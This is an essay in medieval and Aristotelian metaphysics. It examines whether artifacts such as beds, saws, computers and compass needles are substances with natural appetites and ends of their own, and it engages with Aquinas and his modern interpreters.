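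The buried bed is a harder case for Aquinas than for Antiphon, because Aquinas denies that a living tree and its dead wood are the same substance. The planks of a seasoned bed are dead, so if they somehow sent up a tree, a new substance would have arisen from something of another kind, rather than wood generating its like. Aquinas paraphrases the example without raising this problem.

Antiphon also stipulates that the rotting wood acquires the power to sprout. Wood with a tree's power would naturally produce a tree, and if he had stipulated that the frame acquires the power to produce frames, a bed would have come up. His version is more persuasive because cut wood sometimes takes root, while nobody has seen a bed frame produce another.

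Defenders of the bed argument might ask whether copying counts as reproduction, since a carpenter who measures an old bed and builds a matching one has, in a sense, made a bed from a bed. Aristotle can't dismiss this just because the carpenter is outside help, since he himself says that "man is begotten by man and by the sun as well". A better answer is that the old bed does nothing while the carpenter copies it, whereas a horse's body does much of the work of producing a foal. A machine that builds machines would also do some of the work, so it needs separate treatment.

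A modest claim survives all this, which is that nothing in a bed, left to itself, has the power to arrange other material into a bed. The explanation for that arrangement lies outside the bed, in a carpenter. Observation supports this claim well, but it does not establish that the arrangement is an accident or settle what a finished bed can do.

### From origins to ends

The two passages about the bed concern where a form comes from. They don't mention what beds are for, and a reader could accept everything in them without having any opinion about ends.

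Aristotle connects nature with ends only afterwards. In the next chapter of the *Physics*, he argues that if something changes continuously toward an end, the last stage is what the change is for. He immediately adds that the end must be what is best, not just what comes last, and mocks a poet who had described a man's death as the end for which he was born. On Scharle's account of the book's structure, Aristotle has to combine the conclusion that form is nature with a separate argument that nature is for the sake of something before he concludes that form is what natural change is for.

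Even this conclusion, that a form is an end where it is a nature, covers only natural things. Thomists want to say that a thing whose form is not a nature has no end of its own, but this does not follow. In the same way, the fact that all dogs are mortal does not imply that everything else is immortal.

The missing premise would have to be something like "a thing has an end of its own only if its form came to it by nature." If "by nature" means "from a parent of the same kind", the premise is false, because a mule comes from a horse and a donkey, yet it grows toward maturity and its teeth are good for it. If "by nature" includes any kind of natural generation, the mule qualifies, but the premise then rules out the bed only because a carpenter made it. That assumes what the Thomist set out to prove, that what people make has no end of its own. He needs an independent reason to think that a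 form which a craftsman imposes cannot give a thing an end, and the obvious candidate is Aquinas's claim that such a form never makes its materials into a single substance.

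## Why Aquinas says an artifact is not a single substance

Aquinas argues that the form a craftsman gives his materials never makes them one substance. His argument starts from what the wood already is when the carpenter picks it up, and it does not rely on the buried bed.

### The complete-being argument

Aquinas gives the most general version of the argument in the *Summa contra Gentiles*, where he asks whether a human being has three souls, one for growth, one for sensation and one for thought. He answers that there can be only one. A substantial form makes a complete thing, so anything the thing gains afterwards lies outside its essence and is an accident. If a soul for growth had already made the body a complete living thing, the power to think would be an accident, like a suntan.

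Applied to a bed, with the implicit steps written in, the argument runs as follows.

1. A substantial form makes its matter into a complete thing that exists in its own right.
2. The carpenter's timber already has such a form, the form of wood.
3. A form that comes to a complete thing, while that thing continues to exist, is an accident of it.
4. The timber continues to exist as wood in the finished bed.
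5. So the bed's arrangement is an accident of the timber.
6. A complete thing and its accident do not make up something that is one in its own right.
7. So the bed is not a single substance, and it belongs among substances only because of its timber.

Aquinas's third step needs the words "while that thing continues to exist", which he leaves out. Hay is a complete thing before a horse eats it, but the form of a horse is not an accident of hay, because the hay no longer exists once the horse has digested it. So whether the materials survive the work matters more than whether they were complete before it began.

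In his commentary on Aristotle's *On the Soul*, Aquinas concludes that a natural body is a substance by its matter and its form, whereas an artificial one is a substance only by its matter, which nature supplied. For him, "the bed is a substance" is therefore true only insofar as the bed is wood. He also says that natural bodies are substances *more* than artificial ones, and Marmodoro and Page (2016), in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, take this to mean that he recognized degrees of substance.

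In the *Disputed Questions on the Soul*, Aquinas rejects a comparison between a soul and the form of a house. A soul gives every part of an animal its existence and its kind. The form of a house or a bed does not do this for its materials, so the house or bed is one only as a collection is one. This is why Aquinas, following Aristotle, thinks that a severed hand is a hand only in name, while a brick pulled out of a wall is still a brick.

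One weak point in the argument is its first step, that a thing can have only one substantial form. Some medieval philosophers, including Duns Scotus, rejected this and held that a living thing has a bodily form as well as a soul. If they were right, a thing that already has one substantial form can receive another, and the fact that the wood is already a complete substance doesn't show that the bed's form is an accident.

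The other difficulty concerns the bed's form. Skrzypek (2023), in *Thomas Aquinas on the Metaphysical Structure of Artifacts*, points out that Aquinas denies that two or more substances can share an accidental form. But a bed has posts, rails and slats, so it is unclear which of them has the bed's form. A Thomist could answer that each piece has its own shape and position, and that "the form of the bed" is shorthand for all of these together. That fits Aquinas's claim that the bed is not really one thing, but it makes it harder to say how a bed differs from a stack of planks, which also have shapes and positions.

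### Whether Aristotle agreed

Aquinas thought he was following Aristotle. In his commentary on the *Metaphysics*, he takes Aristotle to say that artificial things are not substances and that only things that exist and come about by nature are genuine substances.

Corkum (2023), in *Aristotle on Artifactual Substances*, replies that Aristotle never says without qualification that artifacts are not substances. He comes closest when he remarks that "perhaps" houses, implements, and other things not formed by nature are not substances. In the *Categories*, his treatise on the basic kinds of things, a house seems to pass his tests for a substance. We say things of a house, but we don't say "house" of some more basic subject the way we say "white" of a wall. A house can also change its qualities and remain the same house.

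Papandreou (2023), in *Introduction*, reports that scholars agree about the *Categories* but disagree about the *Metaphysics*. Some think that for Aristotle a thing is either a substance or not, and that artifacts are not substances. Others think that he allows degrees of substance. They cite his remark that human beings and plants are substances "most of all", which suggests that other things are substances to a lesser extent.

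Corkum uses the same remark to argue that artifacts are substances, though not fundamental ones. On his view, a house is a substance because it underlies its own colour and size, but it is not fundamental because it depends on natural materials. He compares artifacts with chemical facts, which can explain biological facts even though physics explains the chemistry.

Scholars who deny that artifacts are substances disagree about why. *Aristotle on Artifacts* (Katayama 1999) proposes that Aristotle's criteria for substance are eternity and actuality. According to Papandreou, these criteria also exclude animals that cannot reproduce, because such animals have no share in the eternal. A mule would then be no more a substance than a bed is, which seems a serious drawback of the criteria.

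Papandreou has a different explanation. In *Artefacts as Hylomorphic Compounds* (2023), she argues that for Aristotle a new thing comes into being when a builder makes a house, so the house has a form and is more than altered bricks. But in *The Relation Between Parts and Whole in Artefacts* (2023), she denies that the house is a substance. She relies on a principle in the *Metaphysics* that no substance consists of parts that are actually present in it as substances. A house's bricks keep their own identity, unlike an animal's limbs. The review *Aristotle's ontology of artefacts* (2024) asks why this principle should decide the matter, when Aristotle also seems to treat being prior to other things as a mark of substance.

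Marmodoro and Page think that Aristotle counted artifacts as substances, though inferior ones, because a function unifies them, and that Aquinas departed from this view. Because scholars disagree about Aristotle's view, a Thomist can't settle the status of beds by citing him. The Thomist needs to explain why some forms make one substance out of their materials and others do not. Aquinas never set out a test for telling these forms apart, and his modern readers have tried to supply one.

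### Styrofoam and computers

Stump proposes that substances are "emergent" and artifacts are not. She calls a whole emergent if its properties and causal powers are not simply the sum of those its constituents have individually, outside the whole. For example, hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds a flame, but water puts fires out. On this view, an axe does nothing beyond what its head and handle contribute.

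She concedes that styrofoam considerably weakens this proposal, because people designed it, yet it seems more like water than like an axe.

Styrofoam combines two cases. Chemists make polystyrene by linking molecules of liquid styrene into long chains, and the resulting solid has properties that the liquid lacked. That resembles the formation of water. Manufacturers then fill the plastic with gas bubbles, which make it light and a good insulator. This step looks more like carpentry. A defender of Stump's definition could say that polystyrene is a new kind of stuff and the foam is an arrangement of it.

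Computers are a harder case, and Marmodoro and Page use them as a counterexample to Stump's definition. No transistor can sort a list of names, but a computer can, so the computer is a substance on that definition. Aquinas would have met the same problem with the astrolabe, an instrument for measuring the positions of the stars.

Even if the transistors and their wiring fully explain the sorting, the computer still counts as emergent, because the definition is about the constituents outside their configuration, which leaves out the wiring. If we amend the definition to include the wiring, the computer no longer counts as emergent, but water may not either, for the same reason as Aquinas's magnet.

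Stump could require a substance to have powers that no account of its parts and their arrangement will ever explain. It is then doubtful that anything inanimate is a substance, and whether an oak is one depends on how far biologists can explain its powers with chemistry.

### Bread and frogs

Rota (2004) thinks that commentators, including Stump, attribute too strong a claim to Aquinas when they read him as saying that no artifact is a substance by virtue of its form. Rota points to three passages they overlooked.

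In the part of the *Summa theologiae* about the Eucharist, Aquinas considers an objection based on his own rule that the form of an artifact is an accident. According to the doctrine of transubstantiation, the priest's consecration changes the substance of the bread into the body of Christ, while accidents such as colour and taste remain. The objector argues that bread is artificial, so its form must be an accident and should also remain after the consecration.

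Aquinas says that nothing prevents art from making something with a substantial form, and his examples include frogs and snakes as well as bread. He explains that art produces such forms by the power of natural principles, not by its own. In his earlier commentary on the *Sentences*, a standard theology textbook of the time, he describes how this works with bread. Someone mixes flour and water, fire bakes them, and a substantial form can follow, "by which bread is bread".

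Bread is not an exception to the complete-being argument, because the fourth step requires the material to continue as what it was, and the flour in a loaf doesn't. A carpenter shapes a bed directly with saw and chisel, but a baker puts dough in an oven and waits while the starch swells and the gluten sets. Nobody can then get the flour back.

Theology may partly explain why Aquinas counts bread as a substance, since the doctrine of transubstantiation requires bread to have a substance for the priest to change. Marmodoro and Page acknowledge this but also offer a philosophical reason. Bread is uniform, so every part of it is bread, whereas no part of a bundle of sticks is a bundle. Koons (2025) likewise holds that Aristotelian natural philosophy can count wafers of bread and gobletfuls of wine as substances.

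Bread's uniformity is better evidence that it is a new kind of stuff than that a loaf is one thing. Tearing a loaf in half leaves two pieces, each as much bread as the loaf was. Marmodoro and Page themselves say that a substance's form determines how many of it there are, as with dogs, while containers determine this for water. By that standard, bread seems to be like water. One could accept everything Aquinas says about fire and flour and still think a loaf is a collection of smaller substances.

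The frogs don't have this problem, because a frog is clearly one thing. Marmodoro and Page take Aquinas to mean frogs that magicians produce, like those of Pharaoh's magicians in Exodus. Aquinas and his contemporaries believed that some small animals arise from rotting matter, so a person who prepared the right matter might produce frogs.

The biology is wrong, but there are now better examples. Biologists have raised frogs by moving the nucleus of one frog's cell into another frog's egg, which then grew on its own. The resulting frog eats and croaks like any other, and it would be odd to deny that it is an animal because human skill helped produce it.

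Rota concludes that for Aquinas some artifacts, those that art produces through natural powers, are substances by virtue of their form. Styrofoam, or at least the plastic in it, fits this description because the chemist brings the ingredients together and their own powers form the polymer chains.

But nearly every craft relies on natural powers. A potter's kiln turns clay into ceramic as irreversibly as an oven turns dough into bread, yet a pot is a standard example of an artifact. Chip makers use heat to drive small amounts of other elements into silicon, but few Thomists would say this makes the chip a substance. The natural answer, which seems right, is that the fire produced the ceramic and the potter produced the pot, a new material in an artificial shape. If so, we cannot identify a substance by the use of natural powers unless we can already tell whether those powers gave the material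 a new substantial form or merely altered it.

### Vines and hammocks

A thing's ends may show whether it is a substance or an artifact. Feser (2023), in *Substance, teleology, and intentionality*, imagines Tarzan tying living liana vines into a hammock. The vines tend on their own to send down roots and climb toward the light, but their tendency to work as a hammock comes from Tarzan. Feser counts the vine as a substance because its ends are intrinsic, and the hammock as an artifact because its end is extrinsic.

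He adds a category of aggregates, which have no purpose as wholes. If the hammock falls, dies and turns into a heap that happens to hold back water, the heap looks like a dam, but nobody built it to be one.

On this account, computers are artifacts, however impressive their powers, because their ends come from the people who make and use them. Marmodoro and Page object that the account leaves unclear whether the froglike tendencies of the magicians' frogs are the frogs' own or are imposed by the magician who uses them. Feser can reply fairly easily that the frog catches flies for itself, while the magician uses it to impress Pharaoh. A thing that serves someone else's purpose does not lose its own, as the vines in the hammock illustrate, since Tarzan has to keep pruning them.

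The computer is a worse problem for Feser than the frogs are. He says that intrinsic ends follow from a substantial form, and that the mark of a substantial form is powers that do not reduce to those of the parts. If he is right, we can't say that a computer's ends are extrinsic until we know whether its powers reduce to those of its parts, which was the difficulty with Stump's definition.

Feser also observes that a hammock holds its shape only if Tarzan keeps retying it, while a vine maintains itself. But a stone arch can stand for centuries without maintenance, and a newborn baby cannot survive without care.

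Feser's criterion is also little help in deciding whether an artifact could have an end of its own. If artifacts are by definition things without intrinsic ends, the answer is no, but only because of the definition, and we still have to ask whether a given machine is an artifact in that sense. To use ends as a test, we need some independent way of recognizing a tendency that follows from a thing's own form. The criterion may not be Aristotle's either, since Papandreou thinks Aristotle gave artifacts intrinsic ends and argued from these to the ends of natural things.

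### What the form does to the parts

Marmodoro and Page build their account on Aquinas's remark about the house. They say a substantial form "descends" into a substance, meaning that it is responsible for the existence and kind of every part, at every level. The form of an artifact does not do this. A toolmaker chooses iron for a saw because iron is hard, but the form of the saw did not make it hard. The iron is also why the teeth go blunt and rust.

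A cat, in contrast, makes its own parts. In the embryo, material from the mother becomes flesh and bone according to the form of a cat, and food becomes flesh and bone in the same way for the rest of the animal's life. On this account a computer is an artifact, because its copper was already copper before the computer was assembled.

One difficulty is that a cat contains things that are not distinctively feline. Aquinas thought that flesh came from earth, water, air and fire, so he had to explain what became of them. In his short work on the mixing of the elements, he answers that their powers remain in a compound, but the elements themselves do not remain as actual things. The powers are moderated because the elements' opposed qualities temper one another and produce a quality in between.

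This is harder to believe of atoms. Radioactive carbon decays at the same rate in a living cat as in a lump of charcoal, so the cat's form makes no difference to the decay rate. A Thomist can say that the carbon's powers survive although the carbon is no longer a separate thing. But then why couldn't someone say the same about a house, that the bricks' powers survive although the house is now the only substance there?

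I think the best answer is that a cat builds, replaces and repairs its own tissues, while a house does nothing like this to its bricks. Anyone can observe this difference without first deciding whether the carbon in the cat is "actually" present. It separates animals and plants from houses very well, but it gives less help with water or polystyrene, which don't maintain themselves.

Bread and frogs are also difficult cases. Marmodoro and Page call bread a "deficient" substance because its form pervades every part, but the baker rather than the form brought the bread about. They mention that frogs produced by art also lack self-generating forms, though every part of such a frog is frog.

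Suppose one frog develops from a transferred nucleus and another from an ordinary egg. Both turn flies into frog flesh in the same way. If the first is deficient, it can only be because of how it began, since the two have the same parts and powers. Marmodoro and Page can cite Aquinas's comment on the *Metaphysics* that genuine substances are natural in how they come about as well as in how they exist. But when he discusses artificially produced frogs in the *Summa theologiae*, he gives them substantial forms and doesn't mention any deficiency. It seems better to keep the requirement that the form determine the parts and drop the one about origins.

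### Products of art that are not artifacts

Bread and frogs show that, on Aquinas's own principles, a thing made by people is an artifact in the strict sense only if they made it by arranging materials that remain what they were.

Papandreou finds much the same distinction in Aristotle between an artifact and a thing that art has caused. A domestic olive tree may owe its existence to a grower, but it lives as any olive tree does, so it is a natural being. In *Aristotle's ontology of artefacts*, she also counts theriac, an ancient drug with dozens of ingredients, as natural because it is a uniform mixture, even though it comes about only through art. Conversely, no human art goes into a swallow's nest, but the nest has no more of an inner source of change than a bed has.

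A Thomist therefore can't argue that a machine has no end of its own simply because engineers built it, since by the same reasoning a laboratory frog would have none either. He has to show that the machine's materials keep their own forms and that the machine's form is only an arrangement of those materials. This is easy to show for a bed or a laptop, but it establishes only that the thing is not a single substance. He still needs to explain why such a thing cannot tend toward an end of its own.

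## Natural appetite and ends imposed from outside

A Thomist uses the idea of natural appetite to connect the claim that an artifact is not a single substance with the claim that it has no end of its own. Aquinas discusses natural appetite at length in a relatively early work, *On Truth* (*De veritate*). In the first article of Question 22, he asks whether all things tend to good, including things that know nothing, and answers that they do. This is harder to believe of a stone than of a hungry dog, so he has to explain how something without knowledge can tend toward anything.

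### The arrow and the stone

Aquinas's explanation amounts to two questions about any thing that moves toward an end.

1. Does the thing direct itself to the end? If it does, it must know the end, like a man walking to a place he has in mind.
2. If something else directs it, does the director give it a form that makes the tendency its own? If not, the director merely drives it, as an archer drives an arrow, and Aquinas calls its inclination "violent". If so, the inclination is natural, like a stone's inclination to fall.

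A movement is "violent" here when the thing moved contributes nothing to it, so even a gentle push can be violent. Natural things cooperate with whatever directs them. The stone does so through its heaviness, which for Aquinas ultimately comes from God, so nobody has to keep pushing it. Aquinas says that without such a principle inside them, things could be led to good but could not tend to it.

A thing can tend toward an end without knowing it, as long as whatever directs the thing knows the end. One objection in the article comes from Plato, who held that nobody can look for what he does not know. A man who hunts a runaway slave without knowing what the slave looks like will not realize when he has found him. Aquinas accepts this about the hunter, who directs himself and has to recognize success, but a stone does not have to recognize the ground because something else directs it there.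 He also rejects the opinion that everything with a natural appetite has some natural knowledge as well.

Although a dog that smells food and runs to it seems to know its end, Aquinas argues in *Man's Ultimate End*, from the *Summa theologiae*, that the dog perceives the food but has no concept of an end, and so cannot order its actions toward one. Something else directs the dog, as it does the stone. Strictly speaking, only rational beings direct themselves. A thing can therefore have an end of its own without directing itself, as oaks and dogs do.

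The arrow is itself an artifact, but Aquinas considers only what the archer does to it. A fletcher has already given it a lasting form, with a point at one end and feathers at the other. If the arrow starts to turn sideways in flight, the air pushes the feathers back into line. Because this steadiness depends on the arrow's own shape, the fletcher seems to have given it a form that inclines it to fly point first, even though only the archer inclines it toward a particular target. Aquinas's wording requires only "some form", so a Thomist has to explain why the form given by the fletcher doesn't count.

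### Three levels of appetite

Aquinas's general rule, in *The Objects of the Will*, is that every inclination follows a form. He uses it to distinguish three levels of appetite. Natural appetite follows a form that a thing has, as an oak's roots seek water because it is an oak. Sensory appetite follows a form that an animal perceives, such as the smell of meat. Rational appetite, or will, follows something that the intellect grasps as good. The lower levels continue to operate alongside the higher ones. A woman who has decided to fast may still want the bread in front of her, and her stomach still digests her last meal.

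Matchulat (2021), in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations*, gives the example of a dog that smells chocolate and wants it, though chocolate is bad for dogs. Sensory and rational appetites can be for things that only appear good, but on Matchulat's reading, natural inclinations are always toward real goods, such as staying alive by eating. If that is right, a thing's natural appetites are better evidence of its own good than its desires are.

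Parts and powers have natural appetites too. Aquinas defines natural appetite in the *Summa Theologica* as "that inclination which each thing has, of its own nature, for something". Sight, for instance, has a natural inclination to seeing.

The most general natural appetite is for existence. An objector in *On Truth* argues that everything that exists already has existence, and nothing strives for what it already has. Aquinas answers that "whatever has being desires its continuance". In another article of the *Summa*, *Whether death and other defects are natural to man*, he describes a thing's particular nature as its own power of action and self-preservation. He adds that every form aims to last forever, as far as it can, although among the forms of perishable beings only the rational soul succeeds.

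Aquinas means by this that things resist destruction with whatever power they have. That is a stronger claim than that they last until something destroys them, which is as true of saws as of oaks. A tree grows new wood around a wound. A saw blade springs straight again when someone flexes it, but steel springs back to whatever shape it last settled into. If someone bends the blade far enough to kink it, it will afterwards spring back to the kinked shape just as readily, so the tendency belongs to the steel and does nothing to favor the shape of a saw.

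### From appetite to artifacts

The Thomist conclusion about artifacts can now be derived in steps.

1. A natural appetite is an inclination that a thing has from its own nature.
2. Every inclination follows a form.
3. So an inclination is a thing's natural appetite only if it follows from the form that makes the thing what it is.
4. An artifact's form is only an arrangement of materials, which already have forms that make them what they are.
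5. The natural inclinations found in an artifact follow from the forms of its materials.
6. So the artifact, as an artifact, has no natural appetite.
7. If a thing neither knows an end nor has a natural appetite for it, the thing can serve that end only because something else directs it there.
8. So an artifact that knows nothing has its end, as an artifact, from the people who make or use it.

Aquinas supplies most of the premises, but the conclusion about appetite seems to be a Thomist inference rather than something he states explicitly. He probably comes nearest to it in *Whether observances directed to the alteration of bodies*, the article on amulets, where he grants artifacts natural powers only through their matter. But such a power is an ability to bring something about, whereas an appetite is a tendency toward something suitable. Aristotle's remark that a bed has no innate impulse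 to change is closer in wording, but it does not mention goods.

Oliver (2013), in *Aquinas and Aristotle's Teleology*, quotes a passage from Aquinas's commentary on the *Physics* that compares nature to a shipbuilder who could give timbers the power to form themselves into a ship. Aquinas introduces the comparison with "as if", so he presumably thought that no actual shipbuilder could do this. It is therefore fair to infer that artifacts have no ends of their own, but a Thomist who wanted to make an exception for some machine would be disputing an inference from Aquinas's principles, which is easier than disputing an explicit statement.

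Oliver thinks even an artifact's end is not wholly external. A sculptor can make marble into a statue or a plinth but not a tree or a pen, so the marble is already oriented toward some ends and not others. This is true if "oriented" means "suitable". But the same block is equally suitable for a doorstep, a sink and a gravestone, and left alone it will become none of them. The marble limits the sculptor's choices but doesn't tend toward any of them.

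### A saw left in the rain

Iron has tendencies unrelated to cutting wood. It falls, and it rusts in damp air. In his letter on the hidden workings of nature, Aquinas also says that metals can cool things because of the water in them.

The sawyer wants planks, so he wants a blade that keeps its edge. Hard iron keeps an edge, but it also rusts. In the article on death, Aquinas says that a knife rusts because of the iron's natural disposition, and that the smith would do without the rust if he could.

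If the sawyer leaves the saw out in the rain for a month, rust pits the teeth and the blade sticks in the cut. The rust harms the sawyer's purpose, but it also thwarts the saw only if the saw had a tendency that the rust blocked. The saw had no tendency to cut, since it would have hung on the wall indefinitely without cutting anything. It also had no tendency to keep its teeth sharp. They stayed sharp as long as the metal was hard and dry, and nothing in the saw would have restored them once they were damaged.

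Rust may thwart a tendency of the iron, though. It turns iron into a different substance, and Aquinas says that every corruption is contrary to a thing's particular nature. Yet he has just said that iron is naturally inclined to rust. These claims can both be true if, as he says in the article on death, corruption is natural with respect to the inclination of a thing's matter but not that of its form. He says this about perishable things in general and applies it to the human body, but it should also hold for iron. So if anything besides the sawyer is worse off after the month of rain, it is the iron and not the saw.

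What suits the iron can even conflict with what suits the sawyer. Toolmakers sometimes blacken steel by turning its surface into an oxide, which helps slow further rusting. On Aquinas's principles, this is contrary to the nature of the iron at the surface, but it makes a better tool.

### A good saw and what is good for a saw

People say that oil is good for a saw, much as they say that exercise is good for a dog. Oliver describes a distinction of Aristotle's that helps to separate the two cases, between the goal as the aim of an action and the goal as its beneficiary. Medicine aims at health and benefits the patient. Building aims at a house and benefits whoever shelters in it, and sawing aims at planks and benefits whoever wanted them. Oiling the blade benefits the saw's user, just as varnishing a bed benefits the bed's user, even though the saw seems to be in the patient's position.

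A good saw is one that meets the standard people have for saws, whereas something good for the saw would benefit the saw itself. An animal can meet people's standard because of a trait that harms it. A bulldog with a very flat face, for example, may do well at a dog show but struggle to breathe. We can say that its face is bad for the dog only because the dog has a good that the judges did not choose.

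Saws have no comparable second standard. Some musicians play saws with a violin bow. A carpenter's saw that loses its teeth becomes useless for carpentry but may be perfectly good for music, and it would be strange to also ask whether the saw itself is better or worse off.

Philippa Foot, a twentieth-century British philosopher whom Matchulat quotes, also excludes saws from her account of "natural goodness". She restricts it to living things and their parts, characteristics and operations, and makes it depend on how an individual relates to the life form of its species. She would agree with Aquinas about the saw and the bulldog but not about the stone, since he thinks it has a natural appetite, while on her account it has no natural goodness.

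The claims that the saw, as a saw, has no inner source of change, no natural appetite and no good of its own are different but easy to confuse. For Aquinas, a natural appetite is an inclination whose source is in the thing, so a thing with no inner source of change or rest has no natural appetite either. It is less obvious that everything with such a source has a natural appetite. A uranium atom decays without an outside trigger, and a physicist can accept that the source of the decay is in the atom without supposing that the atom has an appetite for it.

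A Thomist can get from "no natural appetite" to "no good of its own" only by adding the premise that a thing's own good is always something it tends toward. Aquinas cites the definition of good as "what all things tend to", but this does not specify whose tendency matters. If anyone's tendency counted, the oil would be good for the saw because the sawyer wants the blade oiled. So the Thomist has to say that only the thing's own tendencies count. That is plausible for the bulldog, whose whole body works to keep it breathing. But someone who thinks that slashing a painting is bad for the painting itself, and not only for the people who would have enjoyed it, will reject the premise.

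The three claims are separate, so an argument that refutes one may not refute another. If the arrow's feathers are a real source of steadiness in the arrow, that may refute the claim that artifacts have no inner source of change, but it would not follow that flying straight is good for the arrow.

### Heaviness and sharpness

A critic can object that the stone's heaviness is a quality, and therefore an accident, rather than its substantial form. If an accident can ground the stone's tendency to fall, it is not clear why the toothed shape of a saw, also an accident, cannot ground a tendency to cut. Vucu (2020), in *Causal Powers as Accidents*, explains that Aristotle classed powers among qualities and gives parallel examples: a knife can cut because it is sharp, a fire can heat because it is hot, and a stone can break glass because it is heavy.

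Aquinas's answer depends on a distinction between kinds of accident. A pot heated on a stove can cool and still be a pot, so its heat is what Vucu calls a simple accident. Fire, as Aquinas understood it, is hot by nature and could not lose its heat without ceasing to be fire, so its heat is what she calls a proper accident. A proper accident acts as an instrument of the substantial form it comes from. Heaviness can therefore ground a natural tendency even though it is an accident, because it follows from the nature of the heavy body.

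Aquinas applies the distinction to artifacts in his letter. Hot water can heat other things, but this activity goes beyond the water's nature and does not last. He says artificial forms are accidents that do not arise from a thing's species. A blade's teeth do not come from its being iron, since most iron has none.

The critic can reply that the teeth do follow from the blade's being a saw. A carpenter's saw must have teeth, just as fire must be hot, so the teeth could be called a proper accident of saws. The Thomist will answer that the saw is not a substance, only iron that someone has shaped. That answer is consistent, but it relies entirely on the earlier argument that artifacts are not substances. It gives anyone unconvinced by that argument no new reason to think that the saw's form cannot ground a tendency.

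A compass needle is a harder case than a saw. If someone strokes a steel needle with a magnet and floats it on water, it will turn to point roughly north. The person magnetized it on purpose, and the magnetism is a simple accident, because strong heating removes it and leaves the steel. Yet the needle turns with nobody holding it and can keep doing so for years. So an accidental form that a craftsman imposes can ground at least one lasting tendency.

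The Thomist's better reply is that turning north neither preserves the needle nor completes it. The Thomist could instead compare the needle with Aquinas's hot water and say that its tendency is borrowed, not natural, but this is weaker because Aquinas's evidence that the water's heating was not natural was that it did not last, and a magnet's pull does. With the better reply, the Thomist can concede that craft sometimes gives a thing a lasting tendency, while denying that this tendency is toward the thing's own good. The concession is sensible, but it means that showing an artifact's form to be accidental is no longer enough. The Thomist also has to consider what the resulting tendency is toward.

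### Appetite without natural places

The other objection comes from physics. Aquinas thought that heavy bodies have a natural place, and that earth moves down to its place and rests there by the same nature. He also thought that natural motion grows stronger near its end, because the moving thing becomes more like the end as it approaches.

Falling stones do speed up, but not because they are getting closer to their natural place. Suppose one stone is dropped from 2 metres and another from 20 metres. Ignoring air resistance, the speed of each after falling a distance *d* is √(2*gd*), where *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared. At 1 metre above the ground, the first stone has fallen 1 metre and is moving at about 4.4 metres per second. At the same height, the second has fallen 19 metres and is moving at about 19.3 metres per second, more than four times as fast. Physicists explain the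 fall by the gravitational attraction between the stone and the earth, not by a natural place that the stone seeks.

Aquinas also argues for natural appetite without mentioning places. In *Man's Ultimate End*, he reasons that an agent not fixed on some effect would not do one thing rather than another. Salt put in water, for example, dissolves rather than catching fire or turning blue. When reason fixes an agent on an effect, Aquinas calls this willing, and when a natural inclination does so, he calls it natural appetite. Matchulat applies the idea even to electrons.

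Contemporary philosophers discuss similar cases as dispositions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if someone struck it. Every disposition is to do something in particular, so it seems to have the directedness that Aquinas described. A Thomist can therefore give up natural places and say that the stone has a disposition to attract and be attracted by other bodies.

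This reply preserves the idea that natural things have definite tendencies, but it does not show that those tendencies are toward anything good. A glass is disposed to shatter, and shattering is not good for the glass. An atom of uranium-238 eventually emits a particle and becomes thorium. If its disposition to decay is a natural appetite, then it naturally tends to stop being uranium, contrary to Aquinas's claim that whatever exists tends to go on existing.

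Aquinas might attribute the decay to the atom's matter, as he did with the corruption of the human body. But physicists explain the decay by the protons and neutrons in the nucleus, and the number of protons is what makes the atom uranium. So it is difficult to see how the decay could follow from the matter and not from the form.

In a passage that Matchulat quotes from the *Summa contra Gentiles*, Aquinas argues that whatever an agent tends toward in a definite way must be suitable to it, and that what is suitable to a thing is good for it. "Suitable" could mean merely that the thing's nature disposes it to that result, but then decay is suitable to uranium, and calling it good for the uranium adds nothing. If "suitable" means that the result preserves or completes the thing, then decay is not suitable, and having a definite tendency does not establish that an agent tends toward its good.

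A Thomist can use either meaning, but the choice matters for artifacts. If every disposition is a natural appetite, the compass needle seems to have one for pointing north, and the Thomist will struggle to exclude other artifacts. If only tendencies that preserve or complete a thing are natural appetites, the oak has many and the saw has none. But the stone, which Aquinas used to explain what a natural appetite is, may have none either. Foot's restriction to living things then looks more attractive than Aquinas's claim that all things tend to good. Aquinas could still defend that claim by his argument in *On Truth* that natural things tend to good because God directs them to it.

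## Whether God's making leaves natural things with ends of their own

Aquinas held that natural things tend to good because God directs them to it. Thomists also say that a bed has only an extrinsic end, because the people who make and use it direct it to that end. But if the bed's end is extrinsic because its maker directs it, then an oak's end should be extrinsic too, since God made the oak and directs it.

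If God can make a thing for a purpose and still leave it with an end of its own, then being made for a purpose does not rule out having such an end. A Thomist therefore has to explain why a human maker could not do the same, and can't just treat God as a special case.

### The archer in the Fifth Way

The difficulty comes up in the Fifth Way, the last of five short arguments for God's existence near the start of the *Summa theologiae*. *Notes on Finality in Aquinas's Fifth Way* (Weigel 2024) sets out the argument's premises, which are summarized below.

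1. Natural bodies that lack knowledge always or usually act in the same way, and so as to get the best result.
2. So they reach their end by a tendency and not by chance.
3. A thing without knowledge tends to an end only if something with knowledge and intelligence directs it, as an archer directs an arrow.
4. So some intelligent being directs all natural things to their end, and people call this being God.

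Weigel takes "best" to mean what is good for a thing of that kind in its circumstances. Human beings are not the fastest animals, for example, but their feet serve them well enough. He also notices a gap before the conclusion, since every natural thing could have a director without all of them having the same one.

The objection arises from the third premise. An arrow has no tendency of its own toward the target and could just as easily have been shot at a tree. If natural things are like arrows, an oak's growth to maturity is God's end and not the oak's.

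Aquinas answers this in a later article of the *Summa*, translated in *Hylomorphism and Design* (Kronen and Menssen 2012). He accepts that God impresses a direction on natural things as an archer does on an arrow. But he says that what creatures receive from God "is their nature", while what human beings imprint on natural things is outside their nature. So the arrow illustrates only the need for a director, and is a poor guide to how God directs.

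George (2015), in *Thomistic Rebuttal of Some Common Objections to Paley’s Argument From Design*, supports this reading from the logic of the Fifth Way. She rewrites it as two syllogisms and finds that none of their terms refers to intrinsic ends. The opening premise would apply just as well to washing machines. She therefore separates whether a mind ordered something to an end from whether the mind imposed that order from outside or instilled it. If she is right, the Fifth Way can't show whether an oak's end is intrinsic or extrinsic, and a Thomist has to argue separately that it is intrinsic.

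### Timbers that build a ship

Aquinas's commentary on the *Physics* has a better image than the arrow. Some people deny that nature acts for ends, on the grounds that it does not deliberate. Aristotle replies that art does not deliberate either. Aquinas explains in *The Principles of Natural Science* that a scribe does not deliberate about how to form his letters, and that a harpist who deliberated over every string would seem a beginner. A craftsman deliberates when he is unsure of the means, so the absence of deliberation doesn't show that he has no end.

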